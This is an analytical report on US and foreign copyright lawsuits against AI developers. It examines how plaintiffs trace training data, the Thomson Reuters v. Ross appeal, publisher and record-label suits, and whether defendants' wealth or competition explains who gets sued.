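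James's case against Together concerns its RedPajama dataset more than any model. In *James v. Together Computer, Inc* (2026), he and three other authors allege that Together infringed by downloading Books3, repackaging it and offering it to everyone else. They also allege that Together promoted RedPajama with a $1 million chatbot contest. James has since asked to bring a similar claim against Cerebras over SlimPajama, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Darius H. James seeks to file First Amended Complaint v. Cerebras Systems* (2026).

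A lawsuit over one traceable model can also extend to models that nobody has traced. In May 2026 Judge Jon Tigar ruled that the authors suing Nvidia had plausibly alleged that it trained a model called Megatron 345M on their books. He also refused to dismiss their claims about "unidentified models", according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) describes the authors' allegation that Nvidia gave customers scripts for downloading and processing The Pile. Judge Tigar allowed the authors to proceed with their claim that Nvidia contributed to other people's infringement.

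### Suing over the download itself

Tracing a book to Books3 also shows where the developer got its copy. Authors increasingly bring a separate acquisition claim, arguing that downloading a pirated copy infringes copyright whatever the developer does with it later.

The writers who sued Databricks in 2024 put little emphasis on the download. They proposed a class of everyone whose work MosaicML had "used as training data". By October 2025, after Judge Alsup had ruled against Anthropic over its pirated library, the same law firm was using the heading "Salesforce Creates a Library of Pirated Books" in its Salesforce complaint. The class that James now proposes against Together covers works that it "downloaded, copied, stored, used", with the same conditions on registration as the class in Bartz, the Anthropic case. His new lawyers, from Lieff Cabraser, had represented that class.

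The shadow library claim spread because it had already led to a $1.5 billion settlement with Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *List of Cases in which Authors adopt the Shadow Library Strategy* (2025). By November 2025 plaintiffs were making the claim against nearly every major US developer. The following month John Carreyrou, a journalist who had left the Anthropic settlement, joined other writers in suing six developers, including Google and xAI. They pleaded the downloading and the training as separate infringements, Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI Hit With Copyright Suit from Writers*. Publishers led by Elsevier have since brought a similar case against Meta. They allege that Meta took more than 267 terabytes of material from pirate sites and hid its IP addresses while doing so, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

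The filing deadline was probably another reason for the rush, along with Bartz. Copyright claims have a three-year limit, and Together released RedPajama in April 2023, so a careful lawyer would have wanted to file before April 2026 even if Anthropic had never settled.

The acquisition claim is also less secure than its popularity suggests. Judge Alsup later explained that Anthropic could raise fair use again before the jury, but the case settled before it could. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria refused to treat the download separately from the training it was for. If he is right, the acquisition claim normally succeeds or fails along with the training claim.

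Even where judges accept the acquisition claim, it doesn't increase the damages if the authors also win on training, because statutory damages are per work. It gives authors a second chance of winning that award. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a court finds the training unlawful and a 50% chance that it finds the download unlawful. Authors who sue only over training win 30% of the time, while those who sue over both win at least 50% of the time. The award for each book comes from the same range either way.

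Authors whose suits rely on Books3 may also struggle to get a class certified. Judge Alsup left Books3 out of the Bartz class because its files were hard to match with copyright registrations, so authors suing Apple could face the same problem even if they prove that it copied the dataset.

### Lists, recited passages and internal messages

Journalists had already done some of that matching. Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, extracted identifying numbers from the Books3 files, and in September 2023 The Atlantic published his search tool covering about 183,000 of the books. Authors could then check in seconds whether their work was in the dataset. In March 2025 the magazine added a tool for Library Genesis.

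These tools can show that a book is in a dataset, but not that a developer used the dataset. Martinez-Conde and Macknik note that another of their books, *Champions of Illusion*, is in Library Genesis, but they cite no document in which Apple says it used that library.

Plaintiffs can sometimes get evidence from the model itself. If a chatbot recites several pages of a novel word for word, its developer almost certainly copied that text. The New York Times attached 100 such examples to its complaint against OpenAI. Tanzer cites two studies from 2026. In one, researchers extracted large portions of training data from models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI despite safeguards against it. In the other, researchers gave models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek extra training on a few books, and the models then reproduced up to 90% of the text of unrelated books. As she describes them, neither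 study tested an Adobe model, but she argues that Adobe's models can probably do the same because they have a similar design.

When a model recites a passage, this shows that the passage was in the training data, but not how the developer got it, since quotations and unauthorised copies of popular novels are all over the web. Recitation is therefore weak evidence in a claim about how the developer acquired a work. Failure to recite a passage also doesn't show that it was missing from the training data, because developers train models not to recite, as Meta did with Llama.

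Some authors have sued with weaker evidence than traceable data. When the novelists Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad sued OpenAI in June 2023, the company had disclosed little about its book data beyond the names Books1 and Books2. As evidence that ChatGPT had been trained on their novels, they submitted accurate summaries it had written of them, though a model could learn to write such summaries from reviews.

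Martinez-Conde and Macknik also argue that a model able to reproduce a book must contain a copy of it, which would make the model itself an infringing copy. Courts can order infringing copies destroyed, so Apple could lose the model as well as pay damages if this argument succeeds.

Internal messages are often the most damaging evidence, but plaintiffs usually see them only after suing. Meta's discussions about torrenting became public during Kadrey. In the Nvidia case, the plaintiffs first relied on the model cards and later amended their complaint to allege that managers had approved getting books from Anna's Archive. In late April 2026, the judge then ordered Nvidia to hand over information about its shadow-library data within a month, according to Piracy Monitor's *Judge admonishes nVidia of dragging its feet in infringement lawsuit* (2026).

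A leak can expose a company's internal messages about training data before anyone sues. In August 2024 the news site 404 Media published internal Nvidia messages about downloading YouTube videos for AI training. Within two weeks YouTube creators filed a class action against Nvidia, according to Legaltech News' *Nvidia Slapped With Class Action by YouTube Creators* (2024).

### Video datasets and the Ted Entertainment suits

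Video datasets can be easier to search than Books3, because many consist of links. Their compilers usually publish YouTube addresses with timestamps and captions, because distributing the videos themselves would take up enormous space and invite copyright claims. Anyone who wants to train on the videos has to download them. HD-VILA-100M, which Microsoft researchers released for academic use, links to 100 million clips from about 3.3 million YouTube videos. Creators can check whether their videos are on the list.

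By January 2026, Ted Entertainment, the company behind the YouTube channel h3h3, and the owners of two golf channels had used such lists to sue Nvidia, Meta, ByteDance and Snap. They argue that because the datasets contain only links, a developer that trained on the videos must have downloaded them, and that it had to get around YouTube's protections against downloading to do so.

Getting around such protections violates a separate part of US copyright law, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Damages are lower, at $200 to $2,500 per act, but courts have generally not required owners to register their work before suing under this section. That helps YouTube creators, who rarely register their work. If the claim succeeds, many more people could afford to sue over data they can trace.

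The links are still weaker evidence than a copy of a book would be. They show that a video was available to anyone using the dataset, but a developer may have fetched only some of the videos, and creators regularly delete old ones. The plaintiffs will probably need the companies' download records to prove which videos each company copied.

### Most people who used the data were never sued

Third parties downloaded RedPajama more than 190,000 times between April and October 2023, according to James's complaint against Together. Even if each of them downloaded it 100 times, there would have been about 1,900 downloaders, and only a handful have been sued.

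The small developers left alone were often very open about their data. EleutherAI compiled The Pile, described Books3 in print and trained GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and Pythia on the collection. Mike Huckabee, the former governor of Arkansas, and other authors sued EleutherAI, Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg in October 2023, but they soon dropped EleutherAI and continued against the companies. Together created RedPajama with several other groups, including researchers at Stanford and ETH Zurich, but James sued only Together. A difference in traceability can't explain that choice, because the universities helped create the same dataset.

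Together and Cerebras come closest to being small defendants in this group, though investors had valued Together at $3.3 billion and Cerebras at $8.1 billion in the year they were sued. They may still try to benefit from courts' sympathy towards research. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *James v. Cerebras Systems* reports that both may raise the question of whether training on copyrighted work for academic research is fair use.

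The arithmetic from the previous section helps explain why openness alone rarely leads to a suit. If lawyers had a 90% chance of recovering everything from a $20 million company because it published all its sources, their average fee at 25% would be $4.5 million, less than half the $10 million cost. If a company that would pay $1.5 billion kept its sources secret, and the chance of recovery were only 10%, the average fee would be $37.5 million, or about $10 million at the lower rate the Bartz lawyers received. A lawyer could sensibly sue the secretive company and leave the open one alone, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI and EleutherAI.

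But wealth does not explain the suits over OpenELM and SlimLM, two minor research models little known outside the field. Nor does it explain why Apple already faced three suits in November 2025, while Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, was still missing from Chat GPT Is Eating the World's list of companies sued by authors. A likelier explanation is that Apple had published a table of training data that included "Books".

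## The case that competition and failed licensing talks attract the suits

Thomson Reuters sued Ross in May 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT came out. Ross was a small start-up with little money to collect. It had used material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, to build a product that it hoped lawyers would buy instead.

A rights holder may sue to stop a product that takes its customers, or because licence talks went badly and a court case could raise the price. Often both motives are present. A company that wants a rival gone has little reason to settle, while one that wants a licence should settle once the offer is good enough.

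### How Ross learned from Westlaw

Court opinions have no copyright owner, so lawyers pay for Westlaw partly to get what its editors add, including the headnotes. Ross's three founders were computer science students at the University of Toronto. They had entered a competition to find uses for IBM's Watson computer, according to Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in the appeal court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. They wanted a program that would answer a lawyer's plain-language question with passages from court opinions. Ross had about ten million opinions to search, but it first had to train its program to recognize good answers.

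Ross asked for a licence to train on Westlaw, and Thomson Reuters refused, as Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) recounts. Ross then paid LegalEase Solutions to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the writers labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to frame the questions. The "great" passage was usually the one that Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so Ross was copying the editors' judgement about what answered the question as well as their wording. Ross's finished product never displayed the headnotes to users.

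On appeal, Ross said it had used about 25,000 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, according to Law360's *Westlaw Notes Uncopyrightable, AI Company Tells 3rd Circ* (2025). That is less than 0.1%. Thomson Reuters replied that there was no evidence Ross had trained on anything else, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The developer of a large language model, by contrast, may copy nearly everything a newspaper has published, but those articles are a tiny part of the training data.

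Ross competed openly with Westlaw. Its advertisements compared the two products, its executives hoped Ross would serve as a substitute, and some law firms switched to it.

Ross announced its closure in December 2020, seven months after the suit began, so Thomson Reuters had lost a competitor before any judge ruled on fair use. It may have had little to gain in damages. If a court treated Westlaw as one compilation, statutory damages might be no more than $150,000, though they would run from about $1.7 million to $336 million if it counted each of the 2,243 copied headnotes as a separate work.

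### The Third Circuit's ruling

In 2023 Judge Bibas left much of the dispute for a jury, but two years later he changed his mind and rejected Ross's fair use defence without a trial (Bibas, 2025). According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he based his decision on Ross's directly competing product and on the market for selling headnotes as training data. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld his decision. It was the first US appeal ruling on whether training an AI system can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

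The court first considered whether Thomson Reuters owned anything that Ross could infringe. Ross argued that the headnotes followed the opinions too closely to deserve protection. The judges disagreed, because editors had to choose which point of law to cover, which facts to include and how to put them concisely, and those choices met copyright's low requirement for creativity.

To decide whether the use was fair, the court looked at what Ross was training its program to do. Ross argued that training was a new use because no customer saw the headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's reply that training was an "intermediate step" towards a legal research platform, and "minimally transformative at best". Westlaw and Ross both existed to help lawyers find the law.

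The court also concluded that a market in headnotes as AI training material was "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*). Thomson Reuters had already trained its own AI search feature on the headnotes. The Third Circuit's reasoning conflicts with that of Judges Alsup and Chhabria, who had refused to count lost training fees as harm. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, each licence that a publisher signs will help show that a market exists, and so strengthen the publisher's case against developers that did not pay. Judge Chhabria's objection to counting such fees still seems sound.

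How far the ruling applies to chatbots is unclear. Ross's program could only return existing text, and the judges emphasised that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed more directly with the copyright owner than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do, as Jahner (2026) pointed out before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. In its brief, Thomson Reuters also distinguished Ross from generative AI companies, which it said might be able to claim that their systems benefit the public with new creations.

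Rights holders read it more broadly, as in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), published by the Copyright Alliance, which represents them. On the other side, *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) argues that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) had thought an appeal court was unlikely to uphold Judge Bibas's ruling.

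The ruling binds only the federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. But many large American technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so plaintiffs can generally sue them there. A rights holder whose product competes with an AI service now has a reason to choose Delaware.

### The New York Times and OpenAI

Unlike Thomson Reuters, which never wanted to sell Ross a licence, the New York Times wanted a deal with OpenAI. The Times says in its complaint that it approached OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to discuss payment and technical limits on what their products could reproduce. It sued on 27 December. OpenAI said afterwards that the talks had seemed constructive as late as 19 December, and that it learned of the suit by reading the Times.

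OpenAI described the proposed deal as covering the display of Times reporting in ChatGPT with attribution. It had also told the Times that no single source contributed much to its models. This suggests the two companies disagreed about what OpenAI should pay for. The Times can withhold future articles, so a developer that wants them has to negotiate. But a developer has no commercial reason to pay for articles it has already copied unless it faces the threat of a suit.

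Suppose a newspaper has a 30% chance of winning $200 million, and a trial would cost each side $20 million. On average, suing would then gain the newspaper $40 million and cost the developer $80 million. Any settlement between those figures leaves both better off than a trial, so they should settle if they agree about the odds. But they are likely to disagree while the law is unsettled, and that may lead them to court. The newspaper may also want a precedent it can use against other developers.

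The EFF expects most cases to end in bargaining, and calls the litigation "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". The Times's later conduct partly fits this view. It agreed to license its work to Amazon for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Lawsuit or License?* (2025). The Times had spent $10.8 million on AI litigation in 2024, so the Amazon licence may pay for the suit against OpenAI. But the Times had not settled with OpenAI three years after suing.

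The Times also complained of competition. It alleged that Browse with Bing, a search feature that used ChatGPT, repeated recommendations from Wirecutter, the newspaper's product review site, without the links that earn Wirecutter a commission. Readers who got the recommendations this way had no need to visit Wirecutter.

It is hard to test whether failed licensing talks lead to lawsuits. Talks that fail quietly usually leave no public record, so nobody can say what share of failed talks ends in court. In the Meta case, the company explored licences with book publishers before it turned to Library Genesis, but the plaintiffs were thirteen authors, not the publishers it had negotiated with.

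### Cohere and Perplexity

Perplexity runs what it calls an answer engine, which searches the web, reads the pages it finds and writes a reply. This involves copying articles long after a model has finished training, and the reply can replace a visit to the publisher's site. Because replies usually cite their sources, publishers can see whose work the company used without needing a dataset or model card.

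Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and the New York Post sued Perplexity in October 2024. They cited Perplexity's invitation to users to "skip the links" and said the company had ignored a letter offering to discuss a licence. News Corp, which owns both publishers, had signed a licence with OpenAI five months earlier. Its companies sued the developer that had not paid, although investors had valued Perplexity at about $3 billion, roughly a fiftieth of OpenAI's $157 billion valuation at the time.

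Licensing content from some publishers doesn't always prevent lawsuits from others. By December 2025 Perplexity had a licensing agreement with Gannett, a partnership with Le Monde and a $42.5 million pool for publishers. Three Japanese newspaper groups had sued it by then, and the Times sued that month.

Cohere, a Canadian start-up that sells AI models mainly to businesses, is a less obvious rival to newspapers, but fourteen news and magazine publishers sued it over its training, copies and close summaries of their articles, and invented articles that carried their names. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss much of the case, including the claims about summaries. Summaries have become important to the competition argument because copyright doesn't protect facts, and a short factual summary is usually lawful. The publishers say Cohere's summaries were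 detailed enough to replace the articles.

Investors had valued Cohere at $5.5 billion, so it could pay a substantial award. But it was much poorer than Google or Amazon, which these publishers did not name in the suit.

### The record labels, Suno and Udio

Suno and Udio generate whole songs, with vocals, from a written description. Universal, Sony and Warner sued both in June 2024, warning that machine-made music would crowd out the recordings used to train the models. They asked for up to $150,000 per recording.

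Neither company had published its training data. When the labels typed in descriptions and lyrics of well-known songs, the services produced music that closely resembled the songs, including Mariah Carey's "All I Want for Christmas Is You". Suno later acknowledged in court that it had trained on essentially all the good-quality music files it could reach on the open internet, and argued that this was fair use.

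Investors had valued Suno at $500 million the month before the labels sued. Udio had announced only $10 million in funding, less than the likely cost of a long suit. If the labels were choosing defendants by what they could collect, Udio was a poor choice.

| Label | Udio, at the end of 2025 | Suno, at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Settled in October, with a licence | Still suing |
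| Warner | Settled in November, with a licence | Settled in November, with a licence |
| Sony | Still suing | Still suing |

The terms mostly limited how far the services could compete with the labels' own music. Udio paid Universal an undisclosed sum, and the two companies planned a 2026 subscription service trained on licensed music. To keep the music on its platform and off streaming services such as Spotify, Udio also stopped users from downloading their songs, and many customers objected.

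Warner accepted looser terms from Suno. Suno agreed to replace its models with ones trained on licensed music, end downloads for free users and cap downloads for paying users. Artists could choose whether the service used their names and voices.

These settlements are better evidence than the Times's suit that copyright owners sue to get licensing deals, because the labels got such deals. Suno also had more money to pay Warner by the time they settled, having just raised $250 million at a valuation of $2.45 billion.

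### Why publishers were slow to sue Google

If competition drives these suits, news publishers should have sued Google early. It is one of the richest companies in the world, and since 2024 it has put AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above its search results. But Google also sends publishers many of their readers. A website can opt out of having its pages used to train Gemini, Google's main family of models, but to keep its articles out of AI Overviews, it has to accept restrictions on how they appear in ordinary search.

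If dependence on Google delayed suits, the people who rely least on search should have sued it first, and that is roughly what happened. Writers and visual artists brought class actions against Google in 2023 and 2024. Penske Media, which publishes Rolling Stone and Variety, sued in September 2025, but under antitrust law, which prohibits the abuse of market power. Penske argued that Google was using its control of search to make publishers supply material for AI answers.

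Microsoft is about as rich as Google and has its own search engine, Bing, but Bing sends publishers far fewer readers. The Times sued Microsoft in 2023 and did not sue Google. However, the Times would probably have sued Microsoft anyway, because it was OpenAI's partner and largest investor. The evidence that fear of Google delayed publishers from suing it comes from the timing of the suits, since publishers have little reason to admit that fear publicly.

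Hachette, Elsevier, the textbook publisher Cengage and the novelist Scott Turow sued Google in July 2026 over the training of Gemini (Katz, *Hachette, Scott Turow Sue Google for Using Books to Train AI*, 2026). They allege that Google trained on works that publishers had supplied to Google Books, Play Books and Google Scholar for other purposes (Southern, *Google Faces Class Action Over Books Used To Train Gemini*, 2026). If so, Google's own business records should show what it received and on what terms. The publishers also say that Google competes with them by providing detailed summaries (MediaPost, *Hachette, Elsevier Sue Google, Claiming It Used Their Content To Build Gemini*, 2026).

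Fear of losing search traffic is a weaker explanation for this group, because book publishers sell mostly through shops and online retailers and so have less to lose than a news site. A 2015 court defeat probably mattered more. A federal appeal court in New York held that scanning millions of books for Google's book search was fair use, which made a second suit over Google's copying of books look unpromising.

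The most important change by July 2026 seems to be Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, which gave publishers a recent price for the same kind of work. Publishers were to share the money with authors. Judge Chhabria had also invited plaintiffs to bring evidence of market dilution, which fits a complaint about summaries and competing books. Hachette and Cengage had tried in January to join the existing class action against Google in California, so they had decided to sue Google at least six months before filing their own case.

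### Class-action lawyers and small news sites

Most authors are in no position to negotiate with a developer, and class-action lawyers have no product to protect. These lawyers look for large numbers of registered books, which is why they sue companies such as Salesforce over the Books3 dataset, even though those companies' models hardly compete with novels. Competition may help the lawyers prove market harm, but it doesn't reliably predict whom they will sue.

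When the small news sites The Intercept, Raw Story and AlterNet sued OpenAI in February 2024, a print newspaper could register a month of issues for a single fee. An online publication had to register each article separately for $65, according to Nieman Lab's *The Intercept charts a new legal strategy for digital publishers suing OpenAI* (2024). The Copyright Office introduced a bulk registration for news websites later that year, but it came too late for most of what developers had already copied.

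The three sites therefore sued under another section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits removing copyright information such as an author's name or the terms of use. Owners can sue under it without registering their work, and damages start at $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had published a list of the websites that appeared most often in WebText, the dataset behind its 2019 model GPT-2. Raw Story and AlterNet accounted for more than 56,000 entries. At one violation per entry, the minimum would be more than $140 million.

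Their law firm, Loevy & Loevy, had experience working on contingency, which many of its newsroom clients needed. John Byrne, who owns Raw Story and AlterNet, said he first thought legal action might be possible when the Times sued. The Intercept's general counsel, David Bralow, said the site was more than open to a licence at a fair price. Many publications of that size had either heard nothing from developers or been offered worse terms than the largest publishers got. These sites often complained that no talks had taken place.

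The claim has had little success. One judge dismissed Raw Story's claim because the company had not plausibly shown that removing the notices harmed it, or that ChatGPT was likely to reproduce its articles. Another judge dismissed part of The Intercept's claim and let the rest continue against OpenAI.

| Plaintiff | Main complaint | Who usually pays the lawyers | What a win could bring |
|---|---|---|---|
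| Authors in a class action | Copying of registered books | The law firm, for a share of the recovery | Damages for each book |
| Large publishers and record labels | Copying, and products that replace their work | The company itself | Damages, a licence or limits on the product |
| A direct rival such as Thomson Reuters | Use of its material to build a competing product | The company itself | An end to the competing product |
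| Small news sites | Removal of copyright information | The law firm, for a share of the recovery | Damages for each violation, and perhaps a licence |

### Does Ross show that wealth is irrelevant?

Thomson Reuters v. Ross shows that a rights holder will sue a poor company that competes with it, but leaves open whether wealth attracts other suits. It is also only one case, and Thomson Reuters could easily afford to bring it.

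Ross's poverty did not protect it because Thomson Reuters could gain from suing without collecting any money. A court can order an infringer to stop, however poor the infringer is. If a publisher earns $1 billion a year from a product and a new rival would take 1% of its customers, the publisher would lose $10 million in sales each year. A suit that cost $30 million and stopped the rival would save that much in sales in three years, even if the rival never paid a dollar.

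A plaintiff that mainly wants a licence has little leverage over a developer without much money. If the newspaper in the earlier example faced a developer worth $20 million, its 30% chance of winning would be worth at most $6 million, but suing would cost $20 million. The developer could refuse to pay because the newspaper would expect to lose money by suing. So the defendant's wealth matters much more to a plaintiff seeking a licence than to one trying to stop a rival.

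| Defendant | Competes closely with the plaintiff | Does not compete closely |
|---|---|---|
| Could pay a large award | OpenAI, which newspapers sued | Apple and Salesforce, which authors sued over research models |
| Could not | Ross and, when the labels sued, Udio | EleutherAI, which authors sued and soon dropped |

The patent evidence points the same way, because a defendant's cash mattered little in suits by companies that make things, such as Thomson Reuters.

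For the largest developers, wealth and competition are almost impossible to separate as explanations for the suits. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users makes its owner valuable and also takes readers from newspapers and reference sites. The suits against smaller companies are more informative, but they leave out the companies that nobody sued. Many small start-ups sell AI writing, music or research tools in competition with established publishers and have never faced a claim. Some may take too few customers to matter. Others may rent their models from a larger company, which is a better defendant for the publisher to sue.

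## Which developers have been sued

Each of the three explanations fits some cases, so the full list of suits is a better test than any single case. Ed Lee, a law professor at Santa Clara, keeps such a list on his blog, *ChatGPT Is Eating the World*. His map of 31 August 2026, *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos*, shows 139 suits in US courts. The blog's count was 46 at the end of June 2025. Rights holders filed about 1.4 suits a month between November 2022 and June 2025, and about 6.6 a month after that.

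The pace of new suits has not slowed since August. Lee had counted 148 by 8 October, and plaintiffs filed at least three more that month. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026) counts eight new suits in November. On 4 December Encyclopaedia Britannica sued Anthropic in Delaware, according to Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026). These filings bring the total to about 160.

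### Sorting the 139 suits

Lee counts every case filed, even if a court later merges it with others, so the four suits by authors that became Kadrey v. Meta count as four. He keeps cases that plaintiffs dropped, and he counts a case once if it moves to another court. He also includes suits over scraping, such as one that Google filed, and suits by shareholders who say that directors exposed a company to copyright claims.

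The following breakdown groups the cases by main defendant. "Large developer" means a company worth at least $10 billion when the suit was filed.

| Type of suit | 30 June 2025 | 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Against a large developer | 31 | 92 |
| Against a smaller company | 13 | 32 |
| Against a university or non-profit | 0 | 1 |
| By shareholders | 0 | 6 |
| Not against a developer | 2 | 8 |
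| Total | 46 | 139 |

The eight suits in the "not against a developer" row include three against shadow libraries and two that Brave, a browser company, brought against News Corp. Excluding those eight and the shareholder suits leaves 125, of which 92 (74%) are against large developers. That share was 70% in June 2025, so it hardly changed while the number of suits almost tripled.

Some companies are hard to classify by size. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, has never sold shares at a published price, and the table lists it as smaller. Snap and the Chinese company Kunlun Tech were both worth fairly close to $10 billion. Reclassifying all three would move six suits between rows. The smaller row also includes one early suit each against Anthropic and Perplexity, because Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when music publishers first sued it in 2023, and Perplexity was worth about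 $3 billion when Dow Jones sued it in 2024.

The five most-sued companies account for 66 of the 125 suits, or 53%. In June 2025 the top five had 26 of 44, or 59%.

| Company | Suits by 30 June 2025 | Suits by 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 | 23 |
| Meta | 4 | 16 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 13 |
| Google | 3 | 7 |
| Nvidia | 3 | 7 |
| Perplexity | 1 | 6 |
| Suno | 2 | 6 |

This table counts each suit under one company, and suits against both OpenAI and Microsoft are counted under OpenAI. Microsoft therefore has only three, although it is named first on the docket in at least five of the suits counted under OpenAI. If Microsoft replaced Google or Nvidia in the top five, the top five's share would still be about half.

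OpenAI's share of the suits fell from 32% to 18%, mainly because plaintiffs turned to Meta and Anthropic. Anthropic faced two suits before Judge Alsup's mid-2025 rulings and eleven more afterwards. Anthropic also grew enormously richer over that period, so the counts don't show how much of the increase was due to its wealth and how much to the rulings. Meta gained twelve suits, even though it had won *Kadrey v. Meta*.

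Nine of the 23 suits against OpenAI came from news publishers, which can all argue that ChatGPT takes their readers. By early November, the Seattle Times, Newsday, USA Today's parent company and the Argentine publisher Perfil had also sued OpenAI (Tobitt, 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest*). Textbook authors make a similar argument, telling the court that instructors may stop assigning textbooks if a chatbot can absorb each new edition (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Textbook Authors Sue OpenAI for Copyright Infringement*).

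### Smaller companies

The link between a developer's wealth and being sued is weaker when counted by company instead of by suit. Of the 34 main defendants, 18 were companies worth $10 billion or more when rights holders sued them, 15 were companies worth less, and one is Stanford University. The large companies differ mostly in how often they are sued, about five times each compared with twice for the others.

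Ten of the fifteen smaller companies make music, images, video or synthetic voices, and those ten account for 25 of the group's 30 suits (leaving aside the early ones against Anthropic and Perplexity). Suno has been sued six times, Udio and Stability AI four times each, and Midjourney and Runway three times each. The other five companies, Cohere, Together, Cerebras, Ross and Quizlet, mainly process text and have been sued once each.

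Competition explains this better than wealth does. A music generator sells something close to what a record label sells, while a small company's language model usually doesn't replace any particular book. Evidence is also easier to get in some cases. A film studio can ask an image generator for a famous character and recognise the result, so it doesn't need a list of training data. Both reasons apply to Suno, and we can't tell from the list of sued developers which matters more.

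Three YouTube creators sued Runway, which makes a video generator, in early 2026. A leaked spreadsheet had named YouTube channels whose videos Runway had collected. Runway was worth about $5 billion, so it is small only in comparison with Google. The owner of the astronomer Carl Sagan's rights sued Luma, another video company, relying partly on trademark law. Barkley & Associates, which prepares nurses for exams, has brought a claim against Quizlet, a study app.

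The idea that developers are sued because they are wealthy fits Lovo worst. Two voice actors sued Lovo, a small start-up that sells synthetic voices, in 2024 after hearing what they took to be clones of their own voices. They had a personal grievance and could recognise the copy themselves, so Lovo's wealth seems an unlikely reason for the suit.

Almost all of the 125 suits are against developers that could pay enough to interest a lawyer. Under the earlier assumptions, a lawyer working on contingency needs a defendant that can pay about $160 million. Ross, Lovo and Udio probably couldn't pay that much, and they account for six suits. Apart from Ross and Quizlet, every company sued mainly over text was worth more than $3 billion. No developer of general-purpose language models worth less than $1 billion appears on the map as a main defendant, although many such developers train on the same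 web data.

### Stanford, LAION and EleutherAI

Stanford is the only university or non-profit among the main defendants. EVOX Productions, which licenses photographs of cars, sued it, apparently before suing any company. Stanford's endowment is about $40 billion, so it is a poor example of a defendant without money. EVOX later sued Stability AI, Google and Midjourney, and in late October 2026 ByteDance, so it doesn't seem to have been targeting universities in particular.

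Mike Huckabee and other authors sued EleutherAI, the group behind The Pile, but later dropped it from their suit. Their remaining claims split into two cases. The case against Meta moved to California and joined Kadrey. The case against Bloomberg stayed in New York, where Judge Margaret Garnett refused to dismiss it in November 2025. Neither case name includes EleutherAI, and no court has ruled on what it did.

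Nobody seems to have sued EleutherAI since, despite the wave of suits over Books3. Difficulty tracing its involvement can't explain this, because its role was better documented than anyone's. Its limited money could explain it, as could plaintiffs' worry that a judge would sympathise with non-commercial research.

In Germany, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that publishes lists of links to images with their captions, because one of his photographs was on a list. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* records that an appeal court ruled in LAION's favour on 10 December 2025. German law lets people copy public material for data mining unless its owner opts out. The judges held that an opt-out must be in a form that software can read and act on, not just ordinary language, and that the owner must prove it was valid. Kneschke has appealed to the Federal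 Supreme Court.

Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION in Germany, wanted an order against it, not a large award. He couldn't have got a large award there, since German law has no equivalent of US statutory damages. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright lawsuits v. AI (worldwide)* lists defendants outside the United States that were sued only once, and these were often small. One was Caseway, a Canadian legal start-up sued by the free case-law site CanLII, much as Thomson Reuters sued Ross. If plaintiffs elsewhere sue small defendants more readily, US damages and class actions are probably part of why American suits concentrate on rich ones.

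Too few suits have been filed abroad to prove this. In mid-February 2026, ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of AI copyright lawsuits* listed 107 suits worldwide, 81 of them in the United States and 12 in Canada. OpenAI and Suno, both well-known companies, also face suits in several other countries.

### Rich companies that plaintiffs sued late

By October 2025, rights holders had filed 56 US copyright suits against AI companies, and Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI were the only notable US developers that had not been sued, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Updated Map of US copyright suits v. AI (Oct. 24, 2025)* (2025). Edward Lee, who runs the site, thought the litigation was starting to resemble mass claims over toxic products, in which plaintiffs sue nearly every manufacturer.

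xAI's turn came on 22 December 2025, when John Carreyrou and other writers named it in their suit. It replied to Bloomberg Law with the words "Legacy Media Lies". In November 2026 two publishers and a group of authors brought three separate suits against the companies behind Grok, xAI's chatbot, over pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

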